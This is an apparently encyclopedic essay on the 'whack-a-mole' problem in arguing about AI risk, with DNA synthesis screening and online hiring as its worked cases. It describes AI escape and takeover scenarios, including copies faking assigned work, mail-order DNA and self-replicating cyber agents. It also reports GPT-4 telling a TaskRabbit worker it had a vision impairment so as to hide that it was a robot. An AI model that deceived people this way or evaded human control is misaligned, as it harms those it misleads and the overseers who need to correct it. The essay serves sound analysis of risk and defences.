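# The whack-a-mole problem in explaining AI risk through concrete scenarios

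## What the whack-a-mole problem is

The whack-a-mole problem is a difficulty in public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence. People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often illustrate the warning with a concrete story, and listeners often respond with a defence against that story. The problem arises when listeners treat the defence, which may be a good one, as an answer to the whole warning, although the same catastrophe could come about in other ways. The name comes from the arcade game in which a player hits a mechanical mole with a mallet and another pops up from a different hole.

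A typical exchange has four moves:

1. A listener asks how, exactly, an AI could do such a thing. It is a program running on a computer, after all.
2. The speaker names a *pathway*, a specific sequence of steps by which an AI could cause large harm. Perhaps it orders dangerous DNA by mail.
3. The listener names a *patch*, a specific defence that blocks or weakens that pathway. The companies that make DNA should check their orders.
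4. The listener concludes that this takes care of the risk.

The speaker began by warning about the *general risk*, which is the chance of catastrophe from AI by any pathway, including pathways nobody has described, but the patch addresses only one pathway. The *remaining risk* is whatever part of the general risk is left after the patch. It could be almost nothing or nearly all of the original risk, and we can't tell which from the four moves.

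### The argument behind the stories

Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks, and loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Under the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, regaining control must also be extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that misbehaves until someone switches it off does not qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition.

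The general argument for expecting a catastrophe does not specify how it would happen. It starts from the difficulty of giving a machine a goal that is not open-ended. According to an article in the magazine Skeptic, acquiring as many resources as possible will be one of the top strategies for a capable system with an open-ended goal, because materials and computing power are limited and help with almost anything. People need resources too, so the system comes into conflict with them unless it values their welfare. The last step is that the system would win. The essay *Deadly by Default* supports this step by attributing all of humanity's present power to scientific inquiry and the engineering that came out of it. A system that could do hundreds or thousands of years of that work in an afternoon could work out which actions lead to practically any goal.

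A pathway illustrates only the last step of the argument, how an AI might win, much as a sample game illustrates how a strong chess player might beat a weak one. A patch that blocks the pathway doesn't refute the underlying reasoning about goals and resources, though that reasoning may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly: some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but want attention paid because the outcome would be so severe. The same report lists two requirements for the scenarios people usually discuss. An AI must have capabilities that let it undermine human control, and it must use them in that way, whether because someone designed it to or because of a technical fault. Better defences in the outside world make those capabilities harder to acquire but do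 little to affect whether a system would use them.

Still, "how would it do that?" is a fair question. Being clever is different from being able to get things done in the physical world, and the general argument moves rather quickly from one to the other. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the risk seriously but describes barriers that intelligence alone may not remove. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very smart, but they still had to build an enormous, expensive particle accelerator. Medicine depends on facts about the human body that nobody could deduce from pure theory, so someone has to observe them. A listener who asks for a pathway is asking how an AI would get past such obstacles, and "it would be very intelligent" doesn't answer that.

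### Two bad answers

The speaker can decline to name a pathway, usually by drawing an analogy with chess. A novice playing the world champion can be sure of losing without being able to say which moves will do it, since a novice who could predict the moves would play as well as the champion. The logic is fine, but this answer often fails with a doubtful stranger, who asked for a reason to worry and is asked for trust instead. *Meta Alignment: Communication Guide*, a short set of principles for people who explain AI risk to the public, concedes that the answer "can feel like a copout".

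Some anecdotal evidence supports this. In the forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a listener who had heard the comparisons with Stockfish, a chess program, and with financial markets granted that they convey a sense of powerlessness, but found the leap from a chessboard to every kind of action laughable. An AI investor similarly complained to Nielsen, "The doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad".

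When a speaker gives an example of how AI could cause destruction, listeners propose patches for it. The *Communication Guide* considers this unhelpful because, in its view, a superintelligence has endless ways to cause destruction. It advises talking about society's dependence on networked technology instead. This is more worrying when the listener is a lawmaker, because a legislature that has heard about laboratories and missiles might write rules only for those. Computer security professionals would not accept this approach from a client, since two known holes in a complicated system are usually a sign of more.

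The diagnosis is plausible, and many people will recognise the exchange it describes. But the *Communication Guide* reports no survey or experiment, so we can't tell from it what share of listeners conclude from "there is a patch" that "there is no danger", and what share propose the patch only because it seems like a good idea. The guide's principles are one practitioner's advice, and the last of them tells readers to discard any that don't work.

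Some evidence about lawmakers points the other way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, the AI Risk Evaluation Act that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. All three address loss of control and include obligations for developers to assess and mitigate such threats. This suggests that legislators do more than respond to the particular scenarios they have heard. However, a developer could meet such an obligation by working through a few familiar scenarios, and the whack-a-mole problem would then recur among developers.

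Nielsen gives two reasons why the examples tend to be weak, which he counts among the subject's "persuasion paradoxes". First, the most convincing case for a danger would be a detailed, checkable description of how to bring it about, but publishing that description would itself create danger. Responsible speakers therefore leave steps out, and critics then dismiss the account as vague. (Nielsen thinks this vagueness is something to celebrate.) Second, any pathway that a human can describe in detail by definition doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. The examples are therefore limited to pathways that people could think of and felt safe mentioning, and people are likely to be better at defending against those than against the rest. If a superintelligence really could find pathways that people cannot, a listener who judges the general risk by how easily the examples can be patched is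 probably judging it too low.

An account of a danger can be vivid, meaning concrete and easy to picture, and still illustrate the wrong danger. The listener who laughed at the chess comparison did feel fear at stories of a bad actor using AI for surveillance and drones, but noticed that these stories describe people misusing a tool, not losing control of it. The natural patch is to keep the tool away from bad people, which would do nothing about a system that escapes from well-meaning ones.

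### Three claims in one

"That takes care of it" can mean at least three things:

- The patch stops this pathway.
- The patch lowers the general risk.
- The patch solves the general risk.

Suppose an AI has escaped human control and plans to cripple a city by hacking the computers that run the waterworks. It has time for one attempt, with an 80% chance of success. The city disconnects the waterworks from the internet, and this patch completely blocks that pathway. If the AI can attack the power company instead, with the same chance of success and the same damage, it will, and the city is in as much danger as before. An adversary's move to another pathway when one is blocked is called *displacement*.

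If the power company had better security, so that an attack on it would succeed only four times in ten, the same patch would halve the risk with everything else the same. That is a large benefit for the little work of unplugging some cables, but it would still leave a four-in-ten chance of a crippled city.

The numbers are invented, but the gaps between the claims are real, and they explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. The listener shows that a defence would stop the pathway and feels entitled to relief. The speaker answers that the AI would simply find another way. The speaker may mean only that the problem isn't solved, but the answer sounds like a claim that the defence is worthless, and a listener who knows the defence is sound will reasonably stop listening. Speakers do sometimes move from the first claim to the second, but "this won't make us safe" does not imply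 "this won't make us safer". Treating the two as equivalent is the reverse of the listener's mistake, which is to assume that a defence that makes us safer also makes us safe.

A patch leaves the adversary with fewer alternatives when it acts on a *shared step*, which is a stage that many pathways pass through. Suppose the attacks on the waterworks and the power company both required the AI to rent computers under a false name. Catching the false name would weaken both attacks.

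### The case for naming pathways and closing them

Some people think the speaker's frustration is misplaced and the listener has the right instinct. They argue that killing everyone, or even disabling a country, is hard, and that some ways of doing it are much easier than others, so the sensible response is to find the easiest ones and make them difficult. In their view, this work never starts if people refuse to discuss particular scenarios on the grounds that there are always more.

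Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the most developed version of this case in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They criticize AI safety researchers for describing loss of control in vague and *a priori* terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could outsmart any containment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues warn that an AI's objectives could clash with human interests. Dubber and Lazar object that neither account gives "action-relevant guidance". Such arguments show that catastrophe is conceivable but leave policymakers to conclude that, barring some sudden leap, they can wait for clearer signs. Dubber and Lazar regard that conclusion as a serious failure. If they are right, vagueness produces complacency too, and a speaker who avoids describing specific pathways to keep attention on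 the general risk may end up with an audience that does nothing.

Dubber and Lazar's own pathway doesn't require superintelligence. A state builds an autonomous AI agent for cyberattacks on power, water and fuel systems. The agent gets loose, copies itself across the internet and becomes nearly impossible to eradicate. Because the scenario is specific, Dubber and Lazar can make specific recommendations. They say governments should not give such agents to proxy groups, and researchers should develop tools that detect abnormal copying between networks. Utilities should divide their networks into segments and keep manual controls and paper records that work when the computers don't. Dubber and Lazar admit that much of this is old advice, which operators have put off because of cost or misplaced confidence. A good pathway may be most useful as a reason to finally take precautions that were already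 worthwhile. Manual controls in a waterworks would also help against human hackers and against AI attacks very different from the one in the paper.

Consistent with this view, Nielsen remarks that a sufficiently strong argument for a danger is likely to change what people do and so avert the danger. By that standard, a listener who hears a pathway and immediately looks for a patch is responding as people should to a warning.

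But Dubber and Lazar also run into the problem from the other side. When they discuss AI control of nuclear weapons, they note that nuclear-armed states now say they prefer to keep AI away from launch authority, and that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm. They then turn to cyberspace, where those limits don't apply, and they reasonably don't assume that a patch for the first pathway settles anything about the second. They too think a prominent remedy could make people feel safer than they are. One of their objections to an international ban on military cyber agents is that it "may induce complacency among defenders", who would lose funding for other protections.

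The disagreement is largely about how many pathways there are, how much they overlap, and how easily an adversary can switch between them. If there are five serious pathways and most run through the same two or three steps, closing them is a sound way to reduce the general risk. If the supply of pathways is endless and switching is easy, each patch does little to reduce the risk. The *Communication Guide* asserts that the supply is endless but doesn't argue for it. The opposite assumption, that the easiest pathways known today are the ones that matter, is no better supported, and it becomes less plausible as the imagined AI gets smarter. The answer could well differ between a moderately capable system next year and a superintelligence later.

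Actual debates about particular pathways give more to go on than the general dispute does, provided one asks the same things of each:

1. Which pathway did the speaker name, and which steps did the account leave vague?
2. Which patch did the listener offer, and does it act on that pathway alone or on a shared step?
3. Does the patch work against the pathway it is meant for?
4. What did anyone conclude about the general risk? Critics may have claimed only that one story fails.
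5. What was the reply? A speaker can produce another pathway, dispute the patch, or argue directly about the remaining risk, and these call for different evidence.

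## Mail-order DNA and the answer of better screening

Perhaps the most familiar pathway in the debate begins with an AI ordering DNA over the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, has told versions of it since the 2000s, including in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In that version, an AI with only an internet connection emails an order to a company that makes custom DNA and ships it by courier. The AI then finds a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing their contents. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it can act on the physical world very quickly and without human help. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

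The obvious patch is DNA synthesis screening, in which the companies that make DNA check what people order and who they are. Unlike the disconnected waterworks in the earlier example, this defence exists, and the US government has been working on it since 2010. So we can ask whether it would work and whether anyone has finished putting it in place.

### What the example was meant to prove

Yudkowsky told the story in 2008 to answer an objection. He had asked readers to imagine a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, so that it does a year's worth of thinking in 31 seconds. The objection is that such a mind would still have to wait for slow humans to do things for it. Yudkowsky replied by asking readers to suppose that human civilization were locked in a box and could touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved at microns per second. We would put all our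 ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know what the quickest way would be, because he didn't have eons to think about it, and offered the DNA order as "one imaginable fast pathway".

He also warned readers not to take such stories as predictions. Every added detail makes a story less probable, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as described once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about a one-in-three chance. So a listener who finds the DNA story improbable agrees with Yudkowsky, who made it up. He also anticipates displacement in the chapter, comparing the AI to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer and tries another route when one is blocked.

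He was more explicit in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. There he calls the DNA story his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would do it. The early steps are much the same in this version, but it ends with the machines spreading through the atmosphere and killing everybody at the same moment. He uses the story to support a more general claim that a sufficiently capable mind with any reasonable channel of influence on the world will have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure.

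The mail-order DNA scenario is a lower bound on what a highly capable AI could do, rather than a forecast. If an amateur finds an open window, a professional burglar could get into the house at least that easily, but might get in another way. Better screening is sensible because it would help close one route, but we would still know little about how many others are open.

However, a scenario can set a lower bound on what an AI could do only if every step in it is possible. If one step is impossible, the general claim needs some other support, so it is fair to question the details. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, which is to work out what shape a protein will take. He says he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts those shapes. But AlphaFold 2 answers only part of the objection,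 because the 2008 story requires an AI that can design new proteins to do specified jobs together, which is a lot more than predicting the shapes of given ones. Nobody has built the self-improving molecular machines in the later steps either, so the story includes an argument that they are possible but no example.

Some writers who worry about AI think this part of the story is a liability. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI could disempower humanity, lists nanotechnology and paying people to mix proteins among "magical" technologies. *Set Sail For Fail?*, another essay that takes the risk seriously, says the "sci-fi" elements of such scenarios are a common reason why others don't. Neither complaint is an example of the whack-a-mole problem, because a listener who thinks the machines are fantasy can dismiss the scenario without proposing a fix.

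Better screening appeals to a listener who accepts the machines in the story and looks for a step that ordinary people could do something about. The mail order is the obvious candidate because it is the most realistic step, and therefore the easiest to propose a rule for. Mail-order DNA was already a normal commercial service in 2008, when some laboratories boasted of delivery within 72 hours.

### How screening works

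An order for DNA gives the company two useful pieces of information, as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out: what someone wants, and who wants it. (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank.) In outline, a careful company does the following:

1. It compares the order with lists of "sequences of concern", which come from organisms known to be dangerous.
2. It checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order.
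3. If either check raises a flag, a member of staff looks into the order, which may include asking the customer about it.
4. It refuses an order that it can't clear, reports a suspicious one to law enforcement and keeps a record.

Screening is meant to stop people. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, justifies the policy by citing the worry that "individuals with ill intent" could exploit biotechnology, and doesn't mention AI in giving that reason. The imagined culprit is a person trying to get something dangerous that biologists already know about.

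This pathway differs from Yudkowsky's, in which the AI orders parts for a machine that nobody has yet invented, rather than a known disease. A list of known dangers would be little help in spotting those parts, though the customer check and any broader judgment about an order's purpose would still apply. A speaker who tells the nanotechnology story and a listener who proposes screening may therefore be talking about two different dangers that start with the same supplier. Screening is a good answer to the danger of someone ordering a known disease, which is the more realistic of the two.

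Published tests have found gaps in screening, but Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* cites one test that suggested toolmakers could close most of the gaps it found.

### The rules so far

The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the industry turned this guidance into its own standards and updated them in 2017, and the government published revised guidance in 2023. Companies were not legally required to follow the guidance or the standards.

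Concern about AI led to a push for firmer screening. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. OSTP presented the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI and so get the benefits of synthetic biology.

The framework attaches a condition to federal money instead of regulating DNA companies directly. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone who takes US government funding for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, or a benchtop machine that makes it, only from suppliers that follow the rules and attest to it. The forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* lists what the attestation covers: screening customers and sequences, reporting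 suspicious orders to the FBI, keeping records of orders, and taking some basic information security measures.

So the framework covers a university laboratory with a federal grant but not a company that pays for its own research. A supplier with no federally funded customers has no reason under the framework to attest to anything, and suppliers that do attest vouch for their own compliance. According to the Center for Health Security's *FAQs*, OSTP was still exploring independent audits.

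On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* reads the order as revoking the funding requirement and leaving the way forward "uncertain". A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, counts it as progress because it directed OSTP to add ways to enforce the rules. The two readings are compatible, since the order called for a stricter rule but gave suppliers reason to wonder in the meantime whether the old one still mattered.

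The White House returned to the subject in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Stewart reports that the plan repeats the funding condition and calls for better data sharing so that suppliers can check customers more effectively. It also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, to evaluate the threat. Stewart doubts that the office has the staff or money to do this well.

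The 90 days ran out in early August 2025. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether anyone had replaced the framework, according to Legis1, a site that covers legislation. In early September 2026 ASPR still promised on its page to post an update once a new framework was available.

The one sign that a replacement exists is a statement in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* that the White House released a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. But the paper dates the release to November 5, 2026, and it is only early October 2026, so at least the date must be wrong. Until somebody clears this up, it would be rash to tell a worried listener that the United States has a working replacement.

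Congress could settle the matter by making screening a legal duty. Earlier in 2026, a group that included life scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers asked it to do so in an open letter, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. They wanted the duty to cover both DNA orders and the equipment for making DNA. Scott Weathers, who handles government affairs at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Stewart that leaders from both parties were taking the subject seriously. But the group probably would not have asked for this duty if it were already law.

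Other governments have moved at a similar pace. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a Biotech Act, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

Internationally, DNA screening depends mainly on the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group. Most companies that sell synthetic DNA belong to it, and members commit to screening both orders and customers.

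### Is it an easy defence?

One response to the DNA story is that the companies should check their orders. The idea is simple and needs no scientific breakthrough. Most of the industry says it already screens orders, and two presidents who agree on little else have backed screening. The Washington Examiner article argues that the government need only write into law what responsible companies do by choice. IFP believes there is a credible path to securing the DNA supply in time for it to matter. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the problem full-time, so even a tenfold increase would be cheap by national security standards.

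Yet sixteen years after the first American guidance, the listener's "should" has still not become "must" for everyone who sells DNA.

Part of the explanation is money. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* reports that customer checks at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, produce many false alarms that a person has to review. The cost of this work stays roughly fixed while technical progress lowers the price of DNA. Suppose, using invented figures, that screening costs a company $10 per order. That is 5% of the price when the average order sells for $200, but 20% if competition drives the price down to $50. A competitor that skips the checks can then undercut the careful company by a larger percentage every year. This disadvantage under a voluntary system may be why some members of the consortium were among those asking Congress for a mandate, since a law would impose the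 same cost on their rivals.

Another part is verification. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) says that the Biden administration "permitted dangerous gaps" in companies' compliance by relying on them to vouch for themselves. ARI wants outside assessors to audit suppliers and run realistic tests of both kinds of check. This is reasonable, because a company can truthfully report that it has a screening procedure without knowing how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

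Partial coverage also helps less here than in most areas of safety. If nine drivers in ten wear seat belts, we get most of the benefit of seat belts, because nobody is directing crashes at the tenth driver, but an attacker can look for the supplier that doesn't check. Good coverage still helps, since it leaves fewer such suppliers to find and catches people who are careless or in a hurry. But the last few suppliers matter more than their market share suggests, and a voluntary scheme has the most trouble reaching them.

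The screening case therefore shows a mistake that comes before the whack-a-mole problem. Many listeners have probably assumed that a patch exists because one could. Dubber and Lazar found something similar with power and water systems, whose operators had put off well-known precautions for years. A speaker who replies only that a superintelligence would find another way leaves this mistake uncorrected, although it is easy to correct because anyone can look up who has to screen.

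Policymakers have done better on the whack-a-mole problem itself. Biden's executive order directed action on AI across the economy, and DNA screening was only one item in it, so its drafters evidently didn't think screening would eliminate the risks of AI. Campaigners for screening also mostly describe it modestly. When IFP speaks of "victory", it means a secure supply of DNA. Stewart calls screening a way to close off one important path from near-future AI to a global catastrophe, and also asks for safeguards on AI models.

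### "Some other channel"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an escaped AI. A page on the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, considers whether a few more years to strengthen defences would help. It accepts that compulsory screening in every country and a great effort on computer security could make the world a little more secure, but gives several reasons why this wouldn't help much against an AI smarter than humans.

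The first objection is that even if American regulators made every American company screen, a laboratory elsewhere might fill a suspicious order for a high enough price. This objection is strong at present because rules differ from country to country and membership of the industry's group is optional. Governments could at least partly address it. The Washington Examiner article argues that companies which refuse to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. That threat should work on foreign companies that want American customers, but not on those content without them.

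The second is about the quality of the checks. Would they simply use a blacklist of known viruses, or would they involve more intelligent analysis, and how hard would it be for a sufficiently smart AI to subvert that analysis? Stewart lists four newer screening tools that go beyond matching known pathogens, for example by trying to predict what a sequence would do. Their makers all claim that the tools will stand up to AI, but Stewart calls it "an open and troubling question" whether screening can keep up as AI tools improve. He is thinking of human attackers using the AI tools of the next few years. If the answer is uncertain even for them, it's hard to be confident that screening would stop a superintelligence.

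Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving both problems wouldn't change the outcome, because "any channel to affect the world for good" can also be used for harm. The AI might start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory where it could make its own DNA. They think it would most likely find a channel that we can't anticipate. They conclude that hardening the whole world against the attacks we can foresee would be the most difficult thing humanity has ever done and almost surely wouldn't work, so the time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

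As stated, the claim that a channel for good is always an equally wide channel for ill is too strong. It implies that screening is useless against human beings too, which nobody believes. Nearly every safeguard works by allowing the good uses of a channel and blocking the bad ones. A pharmacy can hurt people as well as help them, so we require prescriptions. DNA companies likewise supply a cancer laboratory and turn away a customer who can't explain an order.

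The argument also needs the premise that the person screening orders can't tell good uses from bad ones when the customer is far more intelligent. This premise makes it much more convincing. A pharmacist can spot a forged prescription because pharmacists understand medicine at least as well as most forgers do. Someone checking the work of a superintelligence would be like a child checking a contract, who may understand every word and still have no idea what it will lead to. Yudkowsky takes this to its limit in *AGI Ruin*. He thinks a much smarter system could probably escape human control just by producing outputs for people to look at.

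People disagree about screening mainly because they have different AIs in mind. If the AI is only somewhat better than human experts, a good check can still tell many bad orders from good ones, and each refusal delays the system. A report to the FBI might also alert people while they could still act. None of this would help much against the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But their reply doesn't show that the weaker kind of AI will never matter. It wouldn't matter if AI jumped from harmless to overwhelming so quickly that there was no dangerous period in between. Yudkowsky thinks such jumps are probable, though in 2008 he declined to offer "narrow confidence intervals". People who expect slower progress have more reason to value better screening.

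The reply is also hard to test, because no evidence about a particular defence can count against the claim that the AI's most likely channel is one we can't anticipate. That doesn't make the claim false, since a novice really can't anticipate the champion's moves. But listing further channels, such as cults and robot laboratories, adds very little support, because a doubtful listener can answer each with another patch. Any force the reply has comes from the argument about intelligence.

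### Screening without superintelligence

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or that no AI will ever want anything, has just as much reason to want DNA screening, because some people already want to cause mass death and one of them could try to buy the DNA to do it. To show what a disease can do, Stewart cites smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone before it was eradicated in 1980.

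Scientists disagree about how large the danger is. Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* quotes one who read testimony to Congress about deliberate pandemics and called it "unbelievably exaggerated". But the same article reports that many experts who disagree about the size of the risk still agree that synthetic DNA warrants some security. This is probably because the harm would be so large, and the checks cost so little by comparison, that even a low probability justifies them.

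AI strengthens this case even if humans never lose control of it. As Stewart explains it, custom DNA is not tightly controlled, so the main obstacle to making a dangerous pathogen in this century has been expertise. If AI systems supply that expertise, society depends more on restricting access to materials. Stewart calls the evidence on how far this has gone "mixed". Screening looks worthwhile either way, because getting every supplier to adopt it takes years, and governments that wait for clear evidence would be starting late.

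Buying DNA is a shared step. A lone extremist, a terrorist group, or an AI that had escaped control and wanted to use a known pathogen might take it, so better checks would hinder all of them. IFP accordingly calls synthetic DNA a "critical chokepoint". But it is a chokepoint only for biological attacks, and an AI that planned to cripple the electricity supply would not need DNA. Screening also does not protect people once an outbreak has begun, so vaccines, clean air and other defences are needed for that.

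Yudkowsky and Soares complain that present efforts are "fully ineffective for this purpose", by which they mean stopping a superintelligence. They may well be right about that. But a listener could easily take them to mean that screening is ineffective in general, which would be false, since it might prevent a pandemic.

Better screening and the control of AI also don't compete much for resources. Fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on screening, so it is not the reason the control of AI is neglected. A more plausible risk is that politicians who pass a screening law will feel they have dealt with AI and give it less attention. The history above shows no sign of this, but for most of that period there was no screening law.

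Specialists in biotechnology governance also use the whack-a-mole image, but draw a different lesson from it. In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, Undheim (2024) reviewed 204 sources on how to govern the combination of AI and engineered biology. He sorts measures by six levels (global bodies, nations, companies, laboratories, individual scientists and citizens) and by four styles of governance, ranging from strict law to leaving things to industry. Screening of DNA orders takes up part of one cell in the resulting table, under strict measures for companies. He compares laws, rules, norms and votes to small mallets, which keep the risk down only if people at every level strike at the same time.

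Undheim uses the game to describe the normal work of governing a technology. He expects a new problem to appear as soon as someone fixes the last one, and takes this as a reason for steady attention. He also passes on advice for scoring well at the arcade game, which is to gaze calmly at the middle of the board and keep the outer moles in the corner of your eye. Someone who thinks this way would keep screening in place while recognizing that it leaves other gaps open.

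The paper reviews the literature and proposes a framework, so it doesn't test whether pressure on all levels at once keeps the risk down. Many of the dangers it covers are accidents, such as laboratory leaks or legitimate experiments that turn out badly. Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's story, which would search for a level that nobody is watching, accidents happen without intent, so every patch against them brings a lasting gain. Human attackers do search for gaps, but they have limited knowledge and patience, and some will give up or get caught. Pressure on every level works less well as the opponent gets better at finding the next gap.

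## An AI that earns money and hires people online, and the answer of stricter platform checks

Yudkowsky's AI can order DNA only if it can pay for it and has someone to open the parcel. To do almost anything in the physical world, an AI needs money, computers to run on and people to act for it. In one common scenario, it gets all three over the internet by earning or stealing money, renting servers and hiring people, who may not know what they are working for.

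The patch for this pathway is stricter *platform checks*, meaning identity, payment and customer checks by online marketplaces, banks, employers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power). In theory, this is a broader defence than DNA screening, because almost every kind of attack, not only biological ones, probably involves getting money and helpers.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

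Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the pathway in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He deliberately leaves out superintelligence and assumes AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. He asks the reader to suppose that for some reason they all work together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could succeed.

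In Karnofsky's account, the danger comes from how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Using figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that a human-level system takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run the system for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, a workforce 5–10% as large as the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The figures are guesses about an AI that arrives around 2036, but the workforce would still be large unless they were wrong by a very large factor.

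Karnofsky grants that switching off the servers, the obvious patch, would make things harder for the AIs, and he devotes an appendix to ways around it. The AIs might persuade, trick or threaten people into renting servers for them. They might stay on a company's own machines and fake the work they were supposed to do, or make a deal with a government. He presents these as examples, which the AIs could combine, and warns against counting on "any particular way of stopping it". His case rests on a more general comparison. If hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet, we would be worried, even if we couldn't say how they would do it.

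This is a good way to name pathways without depending on any of them, since a reader who finds a flaw in one still has to answer the comparison. But the comparison assumes that the copies all have the same goals and can coordinate without anyone noticing, which a reader might well dispute.

Platform checks would also affect some of Karnofsky's routes more than others. An AI that stays on its owner's servers faces no check, because its owner is already the customer. A human ally who rents servers under his own name passes the check honestly. The checks matter most in Karnofsky's other scenario, in which people run very few AIs and one of them breaks out with nothing. It has to hack into some servers, make a few copies of itself, find allies and start earning money. Even then, he points out, an observer might see only some people renting servers for a trading business.

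### What GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit

For several years, the best-known evidence that an AI could hire someone was a 2023 test. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, had the model use TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI included an excerpt in the safety document released with the model.

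The evaluators' fuller account, Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had:

- The researchers chose the task, which was to hire a person to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee.
- They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.
- GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were unclear.
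- When a CAPTCHA blocked the new account, GPT-4 planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. A researcher replaced this reasoning with the idea of asking the worker.

The model did come up with the lie. Nobody had told it to claim a disability, and it wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. The worker solved the puzzle and received five stars and a 10% tip. By the time GPT-4 went back to enter the answer, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again, so the attempt failed.

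The excerpt got more attention than the Alignment Research Center had expected. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay, complains that most people have heard only sensational versions, in which a lying AI manipulates a worker into doing what it wants. The complaint is fair if the story is meant to show that GPT-4 could get money and recruit people by itself, because the researchers supplied the money and the idea of recruiting. But the episode is decent evidence that a model could invent a plausible excuse when a worker became suspicious.

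The same group soon ran a stricter study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. This time people didn't help agents that got stuck, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. In 2023, then, an AI that earns money and hires people online was mostly hypothetical.

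### A marketplace for agents, and an agent with false names

In February 2026 a software engineer, Alexander Liteplo, launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called it "probably just a gimmick", and early jobs included holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's own count of more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents.

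RentAHuman has lasted longer than most gimmicks. On its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, it claims more than 787,000 profiles and invites customers to "Give your AI a body."

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job posts publicly visible there on 20 February and found that 99 had come through channels built for software. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post any of them, since a person can use the same channels. But some accounts posted at intervals of under a minute, which would be fast for a person.

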